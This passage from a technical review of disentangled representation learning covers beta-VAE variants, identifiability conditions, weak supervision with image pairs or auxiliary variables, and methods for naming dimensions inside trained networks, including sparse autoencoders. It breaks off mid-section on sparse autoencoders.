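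Another strategy is to find good settings on a data set with labels and transfer them to one without. The best settings transferred well between dSprites and its coloured version, but not between the other sets. When the researchers chose settings on one data set and judged the result on another with the same score, the chosen settings did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 59.3% of trials. When the score also changed, this fell to 54.9%, little better than chance. The 80.7% rate mentioned earlier, for a single data set and score, cannot be achieved here because it requires labels. Even with perfect settings, a user would not know which of the 50 seeds had worked.

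The study also tested a common claim that disentangled codes make later learning easier. It trained logistic regression and boosted decision trees to predict the true factors from the code. Higher separation scores correlated with higher accuracy on dSprites and its variants, and to some extent on the rooms, but not reliably elsewhere. The study also divided each model's accuracy after 100 training examples by its accuracy after 10,000. A code that makes learning easier should have a high ratio, but better-separated codes did not reliably have one.

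These negative results have a narrow scope. Few of the models were well disentangled, and a code that separates factors more cleanly might help more. The researchers did not test whether people understood explanations based on the codes, and they consider interpretability one of the more promising places to look for a benefit.

### Uncorrelated samples, correlated means

Most of these methods try to make the latent dimensions independent, and by one measure they succeeded. For each model, the researchers encoded 10,000 images, fitted a multivariate Gaussian to the codes and computed its total correlation. They did this for noisy codes sampled from the encoder's distribution and again for the means $\mu$.

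*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, the longer 2020 version of the study with over 14,000 models, found that as $\beta$ increased, the total correlation of the sampled codes fell in the beta-VAE and the β-TCVAE, but the total correlation of the means rose substantially. The rise was milder in FactorVAE. DIP-VAE-I kept the total correlation of the means low, as its penalty on their covariance would suggest. DIP-VAE-II, which penalises the covariance of the sampled codes, had nearly uncorrelated means on the rooms but not on dSprites.

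The likely explanation is that the encoder's noise hides the correlation. A sampled code is the mean plus noise, and the noise is independent in each dimension. The covariance matrix of the samples is therefore

$$\text{Cov}(z) = \text{Cov}(\mu) + \text{diag}\left(\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]\right).$$

The noise increases the diagonal entries of the covariance matrix and leaves the others unchanged. Suppose the means of two dimensions each have a variance of 0.01 and a correlation of 0.9, and the noise has a variance of 0.99. The sampled codes then have a correlation of only 0.009, because nearly all their variation is noise. The total correlation is 0.83 nats for the means and almost zero for the samples.

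Dimensions like these are common in variational autoencoders, which often fill unneeded dimensions with noise and leave their means almost constant. Raising $\beta$ pushes more dimensions into this state. A penalty on the samples has little effect on the correlation of such means, so the correlation of the samples and the correlation of the means can move in opposite directions. To check whether the code's dimensions are correlated, an analyst should therefore measure the correlation of the means, after removing the dimensions that carry almost no information.

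The fitted Gaussian also detects only linear dependence. When the researchers measured mutual information instead, dependence increased even in DIP-VAE-I.

### Why beta-VAEs often find the right axes

Beta-VAEs trained on dSprites often gave size and position their own dimensions, although they should produce arbitrary mixtures of factors if rotated codes are equally good. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, trace this to a computational shortcut.

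They first prove that the evidence lower bound stays exactly the same if one rotates the encoder's distribution and reverses the rotation at the decoder's input. This assumes that the rotated encoder is allowed. Nearly all implementations restrict the encoder to independent noise in each dimension because this makes the calculations easier. A rotated version would usually need noise that is correlated between dimensions, so under this restriction the original and rotated codes usually no longer give the same bound.

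Burgess and colleagues had already suspected that independent noise favours separate dimensions. Rolínek and colleagues turned the idea into a proof, which rests on the extra reconstruction error that the noise causes. Let $c_j$ be the list of pixel changes that result from a small step in dimension $j$, divided by the size of the step. For small amounts of noise, the expected extra error is approximately

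$$\sum_j \|c_j\|^2 \sigma_j^2.$$

For dimensions that carry information, the Kullback-Leibler term essentially fixes the product of the $\sigma_j$, so reducing the noise in one dimension means increasing it in another. The best division gives less noise to dimensions with larger effects. With the noise divided this way, the remaining error depends on the product of the lengths $\|c_j\|$, which is smallest when the $c_j$ are perpendicular.

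Their worked example is a decoder that turns two latent variables into three outputs:

$$(x, y) \mapsto (4x + y,\; -3x + y,\; 5x - y)$$

The coefficients of $x$ have squares that add up to 50, and those of $y$ add up to 3, so the error is $50\sigma_x^2 + 3\sigma_y^2$. If the product $\sigma_x\sigma_y$ is fixed at 1, the smallest possible error is $2\sqrt{150}$, or 24.5. Rotating the code by 45 degrees preserves its information but changes the sums of squares to 30.5 and 22.5. The smallest error rises to 52.4, so the rotated code is more than twice as sensitive to noise.

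However, turning the original axes by about 5 degrees reduces the error further, to 23.2, because the effects of $x$ and $y$ are not exactly perpendicular. The mechanism therefore favours axes with perpendicular effects on the image, whether or not these are the true factors. Wall colour and floor colour have perpendicular effects because they change different pixels, but the effects of hue and brightness may overlap because they change the same ones.

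Like principal component analysis, a variational autoencoder chooses perpendicular directions, but it does so locally, around each image, so its axes can bend across the data set.

To test the explanation, Rolínek and colleagues removed the restriction on the noise. They measured separation with a variant of the mutual information gap, and also how far the decoder's local axes were from perpendicular, where 0 is ideal:

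| Data | Measure | Beta-VAE | Beta-VAE with unrestricted noise | Ordinary autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Separation | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| dSprites | Distance from perpendicular | 0.76 | 1.73 | 1.62 |
| Synthetic, linear | Separation | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Synthetic, linear | Distance from perpendicular | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Synthetic, nonlinear | Separation | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
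| Synthetic, nonlinear | Distance from perpendicular | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

Without the restriction, the beta-VAE lost most of its advantage on dSprites. This is good evidence for the mechanism because the two versions differ only in the noise the encoder may use and the matching change to the Kullback-Leibler term.

### Breaking the alignment with small changes

*Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius, 2021), a follow-up from the same group, calls the original argument technically incomplete. That argument showed that the decoder's local axes tend to be perpendicular, but not which perpendicular axes the model would learn. The follow-up proves that, for a simplified objective, a linear variational autoencoder learns the same axes as principal component analysis. The result gives an intuition for nonlinear models, but not a proof.

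Zietlow and colleagues then tested how much the success of these methods depends on the standard data sets. If the models follow local variation in the pixels, small changes to the images should be enough to turn the axes, even when the factors remain the same. They created such changes as follows:

1. Train a beta-VAE several times and keep the most disentangled and the most entangled model.
2. Train another network to add a faint pattern to each image. The pattern depends on the image's factors, and its purpose is to make the images easier to reconstruct from the entangled code and harder to reconstruct from the disentangled one.
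3. Apply the patterns to the whole data set and train new models on it.

As a control, they added random noise of the same maximum strength to the original images. On the computer-drawn rooms, the average mutual information gaps over ten seeds were:

| Method | Original images | With patterns | With random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
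| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The patterns sharply reduced separation in all the variational methods, whereas random noise did not. SlowVAE lost most of its score even though it also uses the order of images in time, with an assumption that should make the factors identifiable. Permutation contrastive learning (PCL) uses time as well but isn't a variational autoencoder, and the patterns did not harm it. This suggests that the patterns interfered with a bias specific to variational autoencoders and did not simply make the factors harder to detect.

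The results on dSprites are weaker. The beta-VAE's score fell from 0.23 to 0.07 with the patterns, but random noise alone reduced it to 0.14. FactorVAE scored lower with random noise (0.16) than with the patterns (0.20). Zietlow and colleagues suggest that the noise hid minor factors such as orientation, because dSprites images differ relatively little from one another.

Increasing the regularisation strength restored some of the separation on the altered rooms, but mainly once the models had begun to drop factors from the code. A method's success on a standard data set therefore depends partly on how the images were drawn. Zietlow and colleagues designed their patterns to mislead the models, so natural photographs may not be as unfavourable. Their results do not establish whether photographs share the structure that helped the models on the original data sets.

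### When the factors are correlated

Everything so far assumes that the factors are independent, but properties of real images often are not. For example, pictures of the ocean are usually blue. In *Context-Aware Interpretable Representations for Retrieval and Graph Convolutional Network Classification*, Almeida, Kawai and colleagues (2026) warn that forcing a representation to treat "ocean" and "blue" as independent can distort the relations between images. They do not test this, but give it as a reason to describe images by their similarity to typical examples instead.

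Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) show mathematically why correlation causes trouble in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*. People can easily imagine changing foot length without changing body height, but tall people tend to have longer feet. A model with one dimension for each, and a prior that treats the dimensions as independent, will generate many tall people with tiny feet. It assigns too much probability to images that hardly ever occur, and so too little to more common ones.

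Suppose that height and foot length each follow the standard bell curve, with a correlation of 0.9. A model that gives each its own dimension but draws them independently has an average log-probability 0.83 nats per image below the best possible value. A code made of their sum and difference, each rescaled to a variance of 1, avoids this loss because the sum and difference are independent. The sum represents overall size, and the difference represents how long the feet are for the person's height. Träuble and colleagues prove more generally that if the true factors are dependent, the prior is independent and a smooth invertible map connects them, a model can match the data distribution perfectly only if its code is entangled.

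Correlated factors make the problem worse, because an entangled code then fits the data better than the disentangled one, whereas with independent factors the two fit equally well. More data will not help, and an extra penalty on total correlation favours the entangled code even more.

The experiments used the same six methods on data sets in which one pair of factors was correlated. In the rooms, for instance, larger objects went with larger viewing angles. Of the 4,260 models in the study, 2,880 trained without any form of supervision. Träuble and colleagues set how far the paired factors could stray from a straight line. A spread of 0.2, as a fraction of the factor's range, is a strong correlation, and 0.7 is a weak one. They then scored how difficult it was to separate the two factors in the code, where higher values mean more entanglement:

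| Correlated factors | Spread 0.2 | Spread 0.4 | Spread 0.7 | No correlation | Typical uncorrelated pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms: object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08–0.09 |
| dSprites: rotation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Robot arm: two directions of movement | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15–0.16 |

Stronger correlation led to more entanglement in all three sets, but the effect was large only in the rooms set. Even the best of the 180 models trained on that set's most strongly correlated data had two dimensions that mixed object size and viewing angle. As in the sum-and-difference code, one increased both together, and the other captured the small departures from this pattern. The usual separation scores, computed over all factors, were not enough to reveal the problem, because the other factors remained well separated.

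Chen and colleagues had earlier found that a β-TCVAE could still separate two correlated pose angles in some runs. This is compatible with the larger study by Träuble and colleagues, who also found that models could separate weakly correlated factors. But they found that an independence penalty is unreliable when correlations are strong, and people often do not know how strong the correlations are in a collection of photographs.

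An entangled code can mislead people about fairness. If one of two correlated factors is a protected attribute such as sex, a prediction based on a dimension that mixes them may depend on that attribute without anyone intending it. Träuble and colleagues measured this risk by how much information the code's dimensions shared between the two factors, and found that the risk rose as the correlation grew stronger.

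The mixed dimensions still contained the information about the separate factors. The best model for the rooms could reconstruct large objects seen from small angles, a combination that never occurred in its training data. The codes for these images also fell where a linear extrapolation from the training codes would place them. The model had in effect learned both factors but encoded them along rotated axes, which is why a small number of labels can be enough to rotate them back.

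## Fixing the dimensions with labels, pairs or assumptions

Images alone do not determine which axes a code should use, so a practitioner has to add information. They can label some images, collect images in related pairs, record another variable such as the time of day, or assume something about how the factors change the image. These options differ in the effort they take and in what they guarantee.

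### A hundred labelled images

Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, tested how much a small number of labels helps. They used dSprites and the images of cars, toys and computer-drawn rooms, with either 100 or 1,000 labelled images and a large number of unlabelled ones. Each label gives the value of every factor, so labelling 100 images of the plain shapes would mean recording 300 values in total for hue, brightness and size. A hundred images are 0.01% of dSprites and 0.5% of the cars.

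The simplest use of the labels is to choose among models trained without them. For each method, the researchers trained 36 models (six settings and six random seeds), scored them on the labelled images and kept the best. With only 100 labels, the mutual information gap and DCI disentanglement gave much the same ranking of models as most scores computed on 10,000 test images. The SAP score was less reliable because it trains classifiers on the labels, and 100 labels cannot cover all 183 types of car. The beta-VAE and FactorVAE scores are unsuitable because they need new images in which one factor stays constant.

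The labels can also enter the training itself. Locatello and colleagues add a penalty to the usual objective for every labelled image:

$$-\gamma\sum_i \left[-v_i \ln s(\mu_i) - (1-v_i)\ln\left(1-s(\mu_i)\right)\right], \qquad s(\mu) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu}}$$

Here $v_i$ is the value of factor $i$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, $\mu_i$ is the encoder's mean in dimension $i$, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. For an image with a brightness of 0.8, the brightness term in the sum is 0.69 at $\mu = 0$ and reaches its minimum of 0.50 at $\mu = 1.39$, where $s(\mu) = 0.8$. The labels therefore tie brightness to one dimension and encourage that dimension to rise with it, so the analyst knows from the start which name to test, whereas the dimensions of a model chosen by its mutual information gap still need names.

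Training with the labels usually worked better than choosing with them, even though it left only 10 of the 100 labelled images for picking the best model. Locatello and colleagues counted how often the best result on a randomly drawn data set and score came from a model that had trained with labels:

| Quality of the 100 labels | Training with labels won |
|---|---|
| Exact | 70.5% |
| Rounded to at most five values per factor | 64.8% |
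| Each value has a 10% chance of being random | 67.5% |
| Only two factors labelled | 50.0% |

With 1,000 labels for two factors, the last figure rose to 62.6%. The table compares two ways of using the same labels, so it does not measure how much harm imprecise labels do. In separate comparisons, they did little harm to either approach. Locatello and colleagues advise labelling more factors coarsely rather than fewer factors accurately. Unlabelled images still mattered. On the toys, an encoder trained only on the labels did worse than models that also learned to reconstruct images.

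The errors in this study were random. Systematic errors, such as an annotator always judging large shapes to be brighter, could teach the model to mix size with brightness. The results are also empirical, with no proof that a given number of labels is enough.

### Words tied to chosen dimensions

People may find it easier to supply words than numbers. In *Interpretable Latent Spaces for Learning from Demonstration*, Hristov, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy (2018) collect words from a person who shows a robot how to sort objects. The words come in groups, such as "red", "yellow" and "blue" for colour. Their method adds one linear classifier per group to a beta-VAE and gives each classifier a single latent dimension of its own. The colour classifier can predict the colour words only if the encoder puts colour information into that classifier's dimension. Spare dimensions hold properties that the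 person did not mention, such as position. Another person could supply different words for the same images and get a different code.

After training, the method fits a bell curve to the codes for each word. It then adds a curve for unfamiliar objects between each pair of neighbouring curves, averaging the pair's means and standard deviations. If "red" has mean −2 and standard deviation 0.3, and "blue" has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, the curve for unknown colours has mean −1 and standard deviation 0.4. An object with a code of −0.9 is closest to this curve, so the robot would treat its colour as unknown. An explanation could use the same rule to avoid describing an unfamiliar colour with a familiar word.

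The classifiers reward the colour dimension for separating the colour words but do not penalise it for changing with size. If all the red objects in the demonstration are large, the dimension could represent either property, so the tests on rare combinations described earlier are still needed.

### Pairs that share most of their factors

Two consecutive frames of a video usually differ in only a few factors. For example, a robot arm might move one joint while the lighting and background stay the same. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) use such pairs without labels for which factors changed.

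The two drawing programs show why a pair is informative. For a shape with hue 1.2, raising the brightness from 0.2 to 0.8 changes one number in a code for hue and brightness, but it changes both numbers in $(u, w)$, from (0.99, 0.71) to (1.41, 0.28). Someone who knows that only one factor changed can therefore reject $(u, w)$.

The paper proves that pairs identify the factors under these conditions:

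- **Independent factors.** The factors are continuous and independent, and changed factors get new values from the same distributions.
- **A reversible generator.** The function that turns factors into images is smooth, and so is its inverse.
- **A known number of changes.** The model knows how many factors differ within a pair.
- **Enough variety.** For every factor, there must be a chance of drawing two pairs whose sets of unchanged factors have only that factor in common.

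The variety condition fails if, for example, every pair differs either in both hue and brightness or in both size and position. Hue and brightness then always change or stay the same together, so the pairs cannot be used to separate them.

When the conditions hold, any model of the required form that reproduces the distribution of pairs has one dimension for each factor, though the dimensions may be in a different order and reversibly rescaled. Since the rescaling is smooth, each dimension always rises or always falls with its factor, as Marconato and colleagues require for naming. A few labelled images can supply the names and directions, which the pairs do not provide. The theorem assumes that the number of changes is the same in every pair. According to *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023), the number may vary if the model is given the number for each pair.

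In practice the number is often unknown, so the training algorithm estimates it:

1. Encode both images. Say that every dimension has $\sigma = 0.2$ and the means are (1.00, 0.50, −0.40) for the first image and (1.10, −0.90, −0.44) for the second.
2. Compute the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions in each dimension. For equal $\sigma$ it is the squared difference of the means divided by $2\sigma^2$, which gives 0.125, 24.5 and 0.02.
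3. Set a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest divergence, here 12.26. The first and third dimensions fall below it and count as shared.
4. Replace the two distributions in each shared dimension with an average. The means become 1.05 and −0.42 for both images, while the second dimension keeps its separate values.
5. Decode each image from its adjusted code and train with the beta-VAE objective, added up over both images.

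If the encoder puts part of the difference between the images into the first dimension, averaging erases that part and makes both reconstructions worse. Training therefore pushes the difference into the dimensions that the algorithm does not average.

The averaging has two versions. Ada-GVAE averages the two means and, separately, the two variances. Ada-ML-VAE multiplies the distributions, which gives more weight to the one with the smaller variance. For means of 1.0 and 1.2 with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3, Ada-GVAE gives a mean of 1.10 and Ada-ML-VAE gives 1.02.

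The threshold can miss a change even when the encoder is disentangled, although Locatello and colleagues state that it always finds the right number of changes in that case. For example, if hue changes enough for a divergence of 24.5 and brightness only enough for 4.5, brightness falls below the threshold, and the algorithm averages it even though it changed.

The rule nevertheless worked well in experiments on five data sets, including photographs of a real robot arm. The researchers compared 6,000 models trained on pairs with 9,000 trained on single images, and training on pairs gave consistently better separation. Models trained on pairs were competitive even when the researchers chose among them without labels and used full labels to choose the best single-image models. They chose the pair-trained models by their reconstruction error on the pairs, which addresses the problem that nobody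 can tell which unsupervised runs succeeded. A $\beta$ of 1 usually worked best, so the method did not need the extra pressure that makes beta-VAEs lose detail.

Results improved when fewer factors changed within a pair. Knowing exactly which factor changed generally helped too, but incomplete knowledge made results worse. When a pair differed in several factors and the older methods were told only one, they averaged the others as if the pair shared them. Someone unsure which factors changed is therefore better off estimating them automatically.

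The researchers generated the pairs from known factors that varied independently. In a real video, several factors may always change together, and unrelated pairs of frames may differ in every factor. Collecting pairs takes little effort when video already exists, but may be impossible for a collection of single portraits.

### A variable that changes the distributions

Some collections record when or under what conditions each image arose. The identifiable VAE (iVAE), which Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues introduced in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019), uses such information as a variable $a$ to separate the factors. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) explains that the model replaces the fixed prior $p(z)$ with a prior $p(z|a)$ that depends on $a$, and that the encoder receives both the image and $a$. Training still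 maximises the evidence lower bound. The variable could be a class label or, for a time series, the previous values of the latent dimensions.

The dimensions must be independent within each condition, although they may be correlated across the whole collection. Suppose $a$ records day or night. By day, hue and brightness each have a variance of 1, and at night the variance of brightness falls to 0.2. The covariance of $u$ and $w$ is half the difference between the two variances, so it is 0 by day and 0.4 at night. Because $u$ and $w$ are correlated at night, they don't meet the requirement. If only the averages of hue and brightness changed between day and night, the covariance would be 0 in both conditions, and $u$ and $w$ would still fit.

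The guarantee holds only if the variable is available for the training images, the generator is smooth and invertible, and the distributions within each condition belong to an exponential family, a class that includes the bell curve. The variable must also change the distributions in enough different ways. *Beyond ICA* (Wu, 2026) gives the requirement for $d$ Gaussian dimensions as more than $2d$ conditions, which corresponds to one mean and one variance per dimension, plus a baseline condition. Three factors would therefore need at least seven time periods or classes. Day and night can rule out a particular rotation, as in the example, but they do not meet this general requirement.

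The remaining ambiguity depends on how the distributions change. *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning* (Łazęcka and Szczurek, 2026) describes the iVAE as recovering the code up to a linear transformation and a separate rescaling of each component. A linear transformation can be a rotation, so an analyst cannot tell from this guarantee alone which direction is hue. Removing the rotation requires a stronger kind of variation, such as the unequal change in variances between day and night.

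Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, show that the iVAE and several related methods depend on the same comparison between conditions. In their models, an attribute such as time changes the distribution of latent variables, which then produce the image. (They call these variables concepts, whether or not people have words for them.) In their main example, the attribute multiplies a common distribution $q(c)$ by $e^{f(a)\cdot c}$. The logarithms of the densities in two conditions then differ by

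$$\log p(c|a) - \log p(c|a_0) = \left(f(a)-f(a_0)\right)\cdot c + \text{constant}.$$

Taking the difference between two conditions cancels everything they have in common. If two codes explain the data equally well, these differences must agree at matching points. Each difference is a weighted sum of the latent variables plus a constant, so with enough varied conditions, one code must be a linear function of the other, which is why a linear ambiguity remains.

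Yi and colleagues also prove that two models that agree on the observed conditions will agree on a new one exactly when the equalities between the log-density differences extend to the new condition. A code that fits images from morning and noon therefore won't necessarily fit images from night. The framework explains and unites existing results, but deriving each method's conclusion still requires that method's own conditions.

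### Clusters in place of recorded conditions

Wu's paper removes the need to record the condition. It assumes that the latent codes form several Gaussian clusters, each of which acts as an unlabelled condition. It also assumes a decoder made of pieces, each of which is an affine function (a linear function plus a constant). Many neural networks have this form. Three requirements then make the model identifiable:

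- **Domain contrast.** No affine change of the code's coordinates leaves the whole mixture of clusters the same.
- **Mechanism contrast.** Each piece of the decoder has a boundary in the data where that piece alone starts or stops contributing.
- **Interaction contrast.** No two combinations of a cluster and a decoder piece produce the same Gaussian distribution.

The bell-curve example does not satisfy domain contrast because rotating a round cloud leaves it unchanged. Two clusters with different shapes usually satisfy it, so this method can need far fewer conditions than the iVAE.

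With these requirements, the data determine the latent distribution and the decoder up to a single affine transformation, which can still mix hue and brightness. If the dimensions are also independent within each cluster, they can no longer be mixed, and only their order, scale and shifts remain ambiguous.

The result assumes that the data distribution is known exactly, so it doesn't establish how many images a network needs or whether training will find the solution. It also assumes that the decoder has as many outputs as inputs, whereas an image decoder turns a few numbers into thousands of pixels.

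### Factors with perpendicular effects

Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, also use no labels, but their main assumption concerns the way each factor changes the image. The Jacobian of a generator is a table with one column per factor, which lists how fast every pixel changes when that factor increases. The researchers require the columns to be perpendicular at every point:

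$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j} = 0 \quad \text{for } i \neq j$$

Rolínek and colleagues had found that variational autoencoders tend to learn perpendicular directions. Simon and colleagues make perpendicular effects part of the definition of a factor and prove two results. If the factors are independent and at most one follows a bell curve, the data determine them up to order and a rescaling of each. If the factors are dependent, the same holds if each has a limited range and every combination of their values can occur. Some combinations can be rare, so a few small blue shapes among mostly large red ones can be enough.

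The first result does not contradict the impossibility theorem, although the paper describes it as a direct challenge. If the columns for $h$ and $b$ are perpendicular and have lengths 5 and 2, the dot product of the columns for $u$ and $w$ is half the difference of the squared lengths, (25 − 4)/2, or 10.5, so those columns are not perpendicular. Without any evidence from the images, the new assumption therefore excludes the program that starts from $u$ and $w$. The impossibility theorem allows for this kind of inductive bias.

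Perpendicular columns are also not sufficient on their own. Suppose hue and brightness are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A generator converts each to its bell-curve value, multiplies it by a pixel pattern and adds the results. If the two patterns are perpendicular and equally strong, the bent coordinates from the impossibility proof also have perpendicular effects. The paper rules out this case by requiring that, at the end of a factor's range, the image stays finite and the other factors still affect it. Here the bell-curve values would go to infinity. The proofs also require the generator to be analytic (a very strong form of smoothness) and limit how the directions of two competing generators may differ when several factors change at once.

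The theorem also applies only if the properties people care about have perpendicular effects. Hue and brightness often fail this condition. A fully saturated colour between red and yellow has channel values $(V, tV, 0)$, where $V$ is the brightness and $t$ goes from 0 for red to 1 for yellow. Increasing $V$ changes the channels by $(1, t, 0)$, and increasing $t$ changes them by $(0, V, 0)$. For an orange with $t = 0.5$, these directions form an angle of 63 degrees, so the theorem gives no guarantee for this pair.

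Under the condition that every combination can occur, the choice of dimensions can depend on the shape of the region the data occupy. Simon and colleagues give the example of a ball on a field, whose position one can describe by two straight coordinates or by distance and angle. In both descriptions, changing one coordinate moves the ball at right angles to the movement produced by changing the other. On a rectangular field, every combination of the straight coordinates occurs, so the condition favours them. On a round field, some combinations would lie outside the boundary, so the condition would rule them out as the dimensions.

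The experiments support the theory where its assumptions hold. The researchers trained 720 normalising flows, generative networks that can run in both directions, on synthetic data with three, six or nine factors. Flows trained without a penalty for non-perpendicular columns matched the data but failed to recover the factors. Adding the penalty brought recovery close to perfect in many cases, and results were similar for independent and dependent factors.

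In a test on images, much like the one by Rolínek and colleagues, they gave a beta-VAE a more flexible encoder distribution. Average DCI disentanglement fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on the computer-drawn rooms. Enforcing perpendicular effects efficiently on large images remains an open problem.

### The cost of keeping known variables apart

If every variable of interest has been measured, one can tie each dimension to its own variable. Łazęcka and Szczurek show that this conflicts with other requirements when the variables are correlated. They start with an existing code and look for a linear transformation that aligns each dimension with one variable. They measure alignment by summing the correlations between the dimensions and their variables. Their theorem orders four versions of the problem by the best alignment possible in each.

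For illustration, take a code that contains size and redness exactly, with a correlation of 0.8 between them. Applying the paper's formulas gives:

| Requirement | Correlation with own variable | Correlation with other variable | Correlation between dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest alignment | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Compromise, halfway setting | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Uncorrelated dimensions | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
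| Each dimension correlates only with its own variable | 0.60 | 0.00 | −0.80 |

In the first row, the dimensions are size and redness themselves, which is the disentangled code. In the last row, the dimension for size equals (size − 0.8 × redness)/0.6. Its correlations look ideal, but recolouring a shape would change its "size", and an explanation could attribute an effect of colour to size. Requiring uncorrelated dimensions causes a milder version of the same problem.

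Strong alignment doesn't prove disentanglement either. If the code encoded redness but not size, the dimension that best matched size would be redness, with a correlation of 0.8.

The transformations have closed formulas and work on codes from trained networks, so they need little computation once the measurements exist. They are limited to linear relations and measured variables.

### Which remedy to use

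| What is available | What to use | What is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Only single images, with no credible assumption about the factors | Several unsupervised runs, with inspection of the results | Nothing about which axes the code will use |
| About 100 images with labels for most factors | Labels in the training objective, or to choose among trained models | No formal guarantee, but good separation in tests on standard data sets |
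| Words for a few properties | One classifier per group of words, each tied to one dimension | No formal guarantee; a dimension may follow a correlated property too |
| Pairs of images that differ in a few factors | Ada-GVAE or Ada-ML-VAE | In theory, each factor up to order and rescaling, if the factors are independent, the number of changes is known and the pairs are varied enough |
| A recorded variable that changes the factors' distributions | iVAE | A code up to a linear transformation and rescaling, with enough conditions; fixing the axes takes stronger variation |
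| Good reason to expect Gaussian clusters in the code | A mixture prior with a piecewise affine decoder | In theory, a code up to an affine transformation, or up to order, scale and shifts if the dimensions are independent within clusters |
| Good reason to expect perpendicular effects | A generator with a penalty on its Jacobian | In theory, each factor up to order and rescaling, if the factors are independent or all combinations occur, and the further conditions hold |
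| Measurements of every variable of interest | A linear transformation of an existing code | The strongest linear alignment the code allows, usually at the price of correlated dimensions when the variables are correlated |

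## Finding named dimensions inside trained models

Each layer of a trained image classifier turns an image into a list of numbers, called activations, and the later layers compute the prediction from them. A single activation rarely matches a property that people can name, because networks tend to spread one property over many activations and use each activation for several properties. An analyst can translate these activations into dimensions that people can name without changing the classifier.

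### An invertible translation

*A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations* (Esser, Rombach and Ommer, 2020) splits a network in two at a chosen layer. The first part turns an image into activations $z$, and the second part computes the output from $z$. Between them, the paper adds a network $T$ that rewrites $z$ as blocks of numbers, with one block per concept and a residual block for everything else. Because $T$ is invertible, one can change a block, such as the one for colour, convert the result back into activations and run the second part on them. If no block is changed, the second part receives the original activations, which avoids the loss of detail that an image decoder can cause.

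Training uses pairs of images that share a known concept $F$, such as two digits of the same colour. For the activations $z^a$ and $z^b$ of such a pair, it minimises

$$\|T(z^a)\|^2 + \sum_{k\neq F}\|T(z^b)_k\|^2 + \frac{\|T(z^b)_F - r\,T(z^a)_F\|^2}{1-r^2} - \log|T'(z^a)| - \log|T'(z^b)|$$

where $T(z)_k$ is block $k$ and $r$, between 0 and 1, is the expected correlation between the two images in the shared block. The squared terms keep the numbers close to a standard bell curve. The last two terms measure how much $T$ stretches or shrinks the space around each point, and they stop it from shrinking everything to zero.

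Suppose $r = 0.9$ and the colour block is a single number, equal to 1.0 for the first image. If the number for the second image is 0.8, the fraction is 0.05. If it is −0.5, the fraction is 10.3. The loss is therefore lower when the two colour blocks are similar, but similarity between the digit blocks does not lower it in this way. If colour information ended up in the digit block, moving it to the colour block would lower the loss.

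The paired images must differ freely in everything else, or the colour block could also encode information about the digit. A similar problem appeared when Esser and colleagues trained $T$ on CelebA faces without pairs and computed a direction for beards from examples with and without beards. In three of the four examples they show, moving along this direction also changed the person's gender.

Pairs can be hard to collect, so a user can also define a concept with two sketches, for instance one with round curves and one with angular ones. A style-transfer algorithm redraws each training image in both styles, producing pairs that differ in roundness. The same loss applies, with the roles of the blocks swapped.

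They tested a digit classifier with about 97% accuracy on randomly coloured digits, using the 64 activations just before its final layer. They assigned 22 dimensions to the digit, 11 to colour and the other 31 to a residual block, based on how strongly the activations of paired images correlated. They then varied one block at random and kept the others fixed. Changing the digit block changed the predicted class, while changing the colour block had almost no effect. The activations contained information about colour that the prediction hardly used, so finding a concept in a layer does not show that the prediction depends on it. In a ResNet-50 trained on animal faces, the output was sensitive to roundness but not to greyness.

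The method can also produce activations that no real image would cause, and the classifier's response to them may be misleading. Each name applies to a whole block, so an explanation can attribute a prediction to "colour" without showing which colour mattered.

### More features than activations

An analyst who has no pairs or labels can use a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a few active features out of a large set. Much of the evidence about sparse autoencoders comes from language models. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in March 2024. Their encoder computes each feature's value from the activations $x$ and replaces negative values with zero:

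$$f_i(x) = \max\left(0,\; w_i\cdot x + b_i\right)$$

The decoder adds up one direction $d_i$ per feature, weighted by these values, plus a constant: $\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$. Training minimises

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

averaged over the data. The first term is the reconstruction error, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on active features. Multiplying by the length of $d_i$ prevents the autoencoder from avoiding the penalty with tiny feature values and very long directions.

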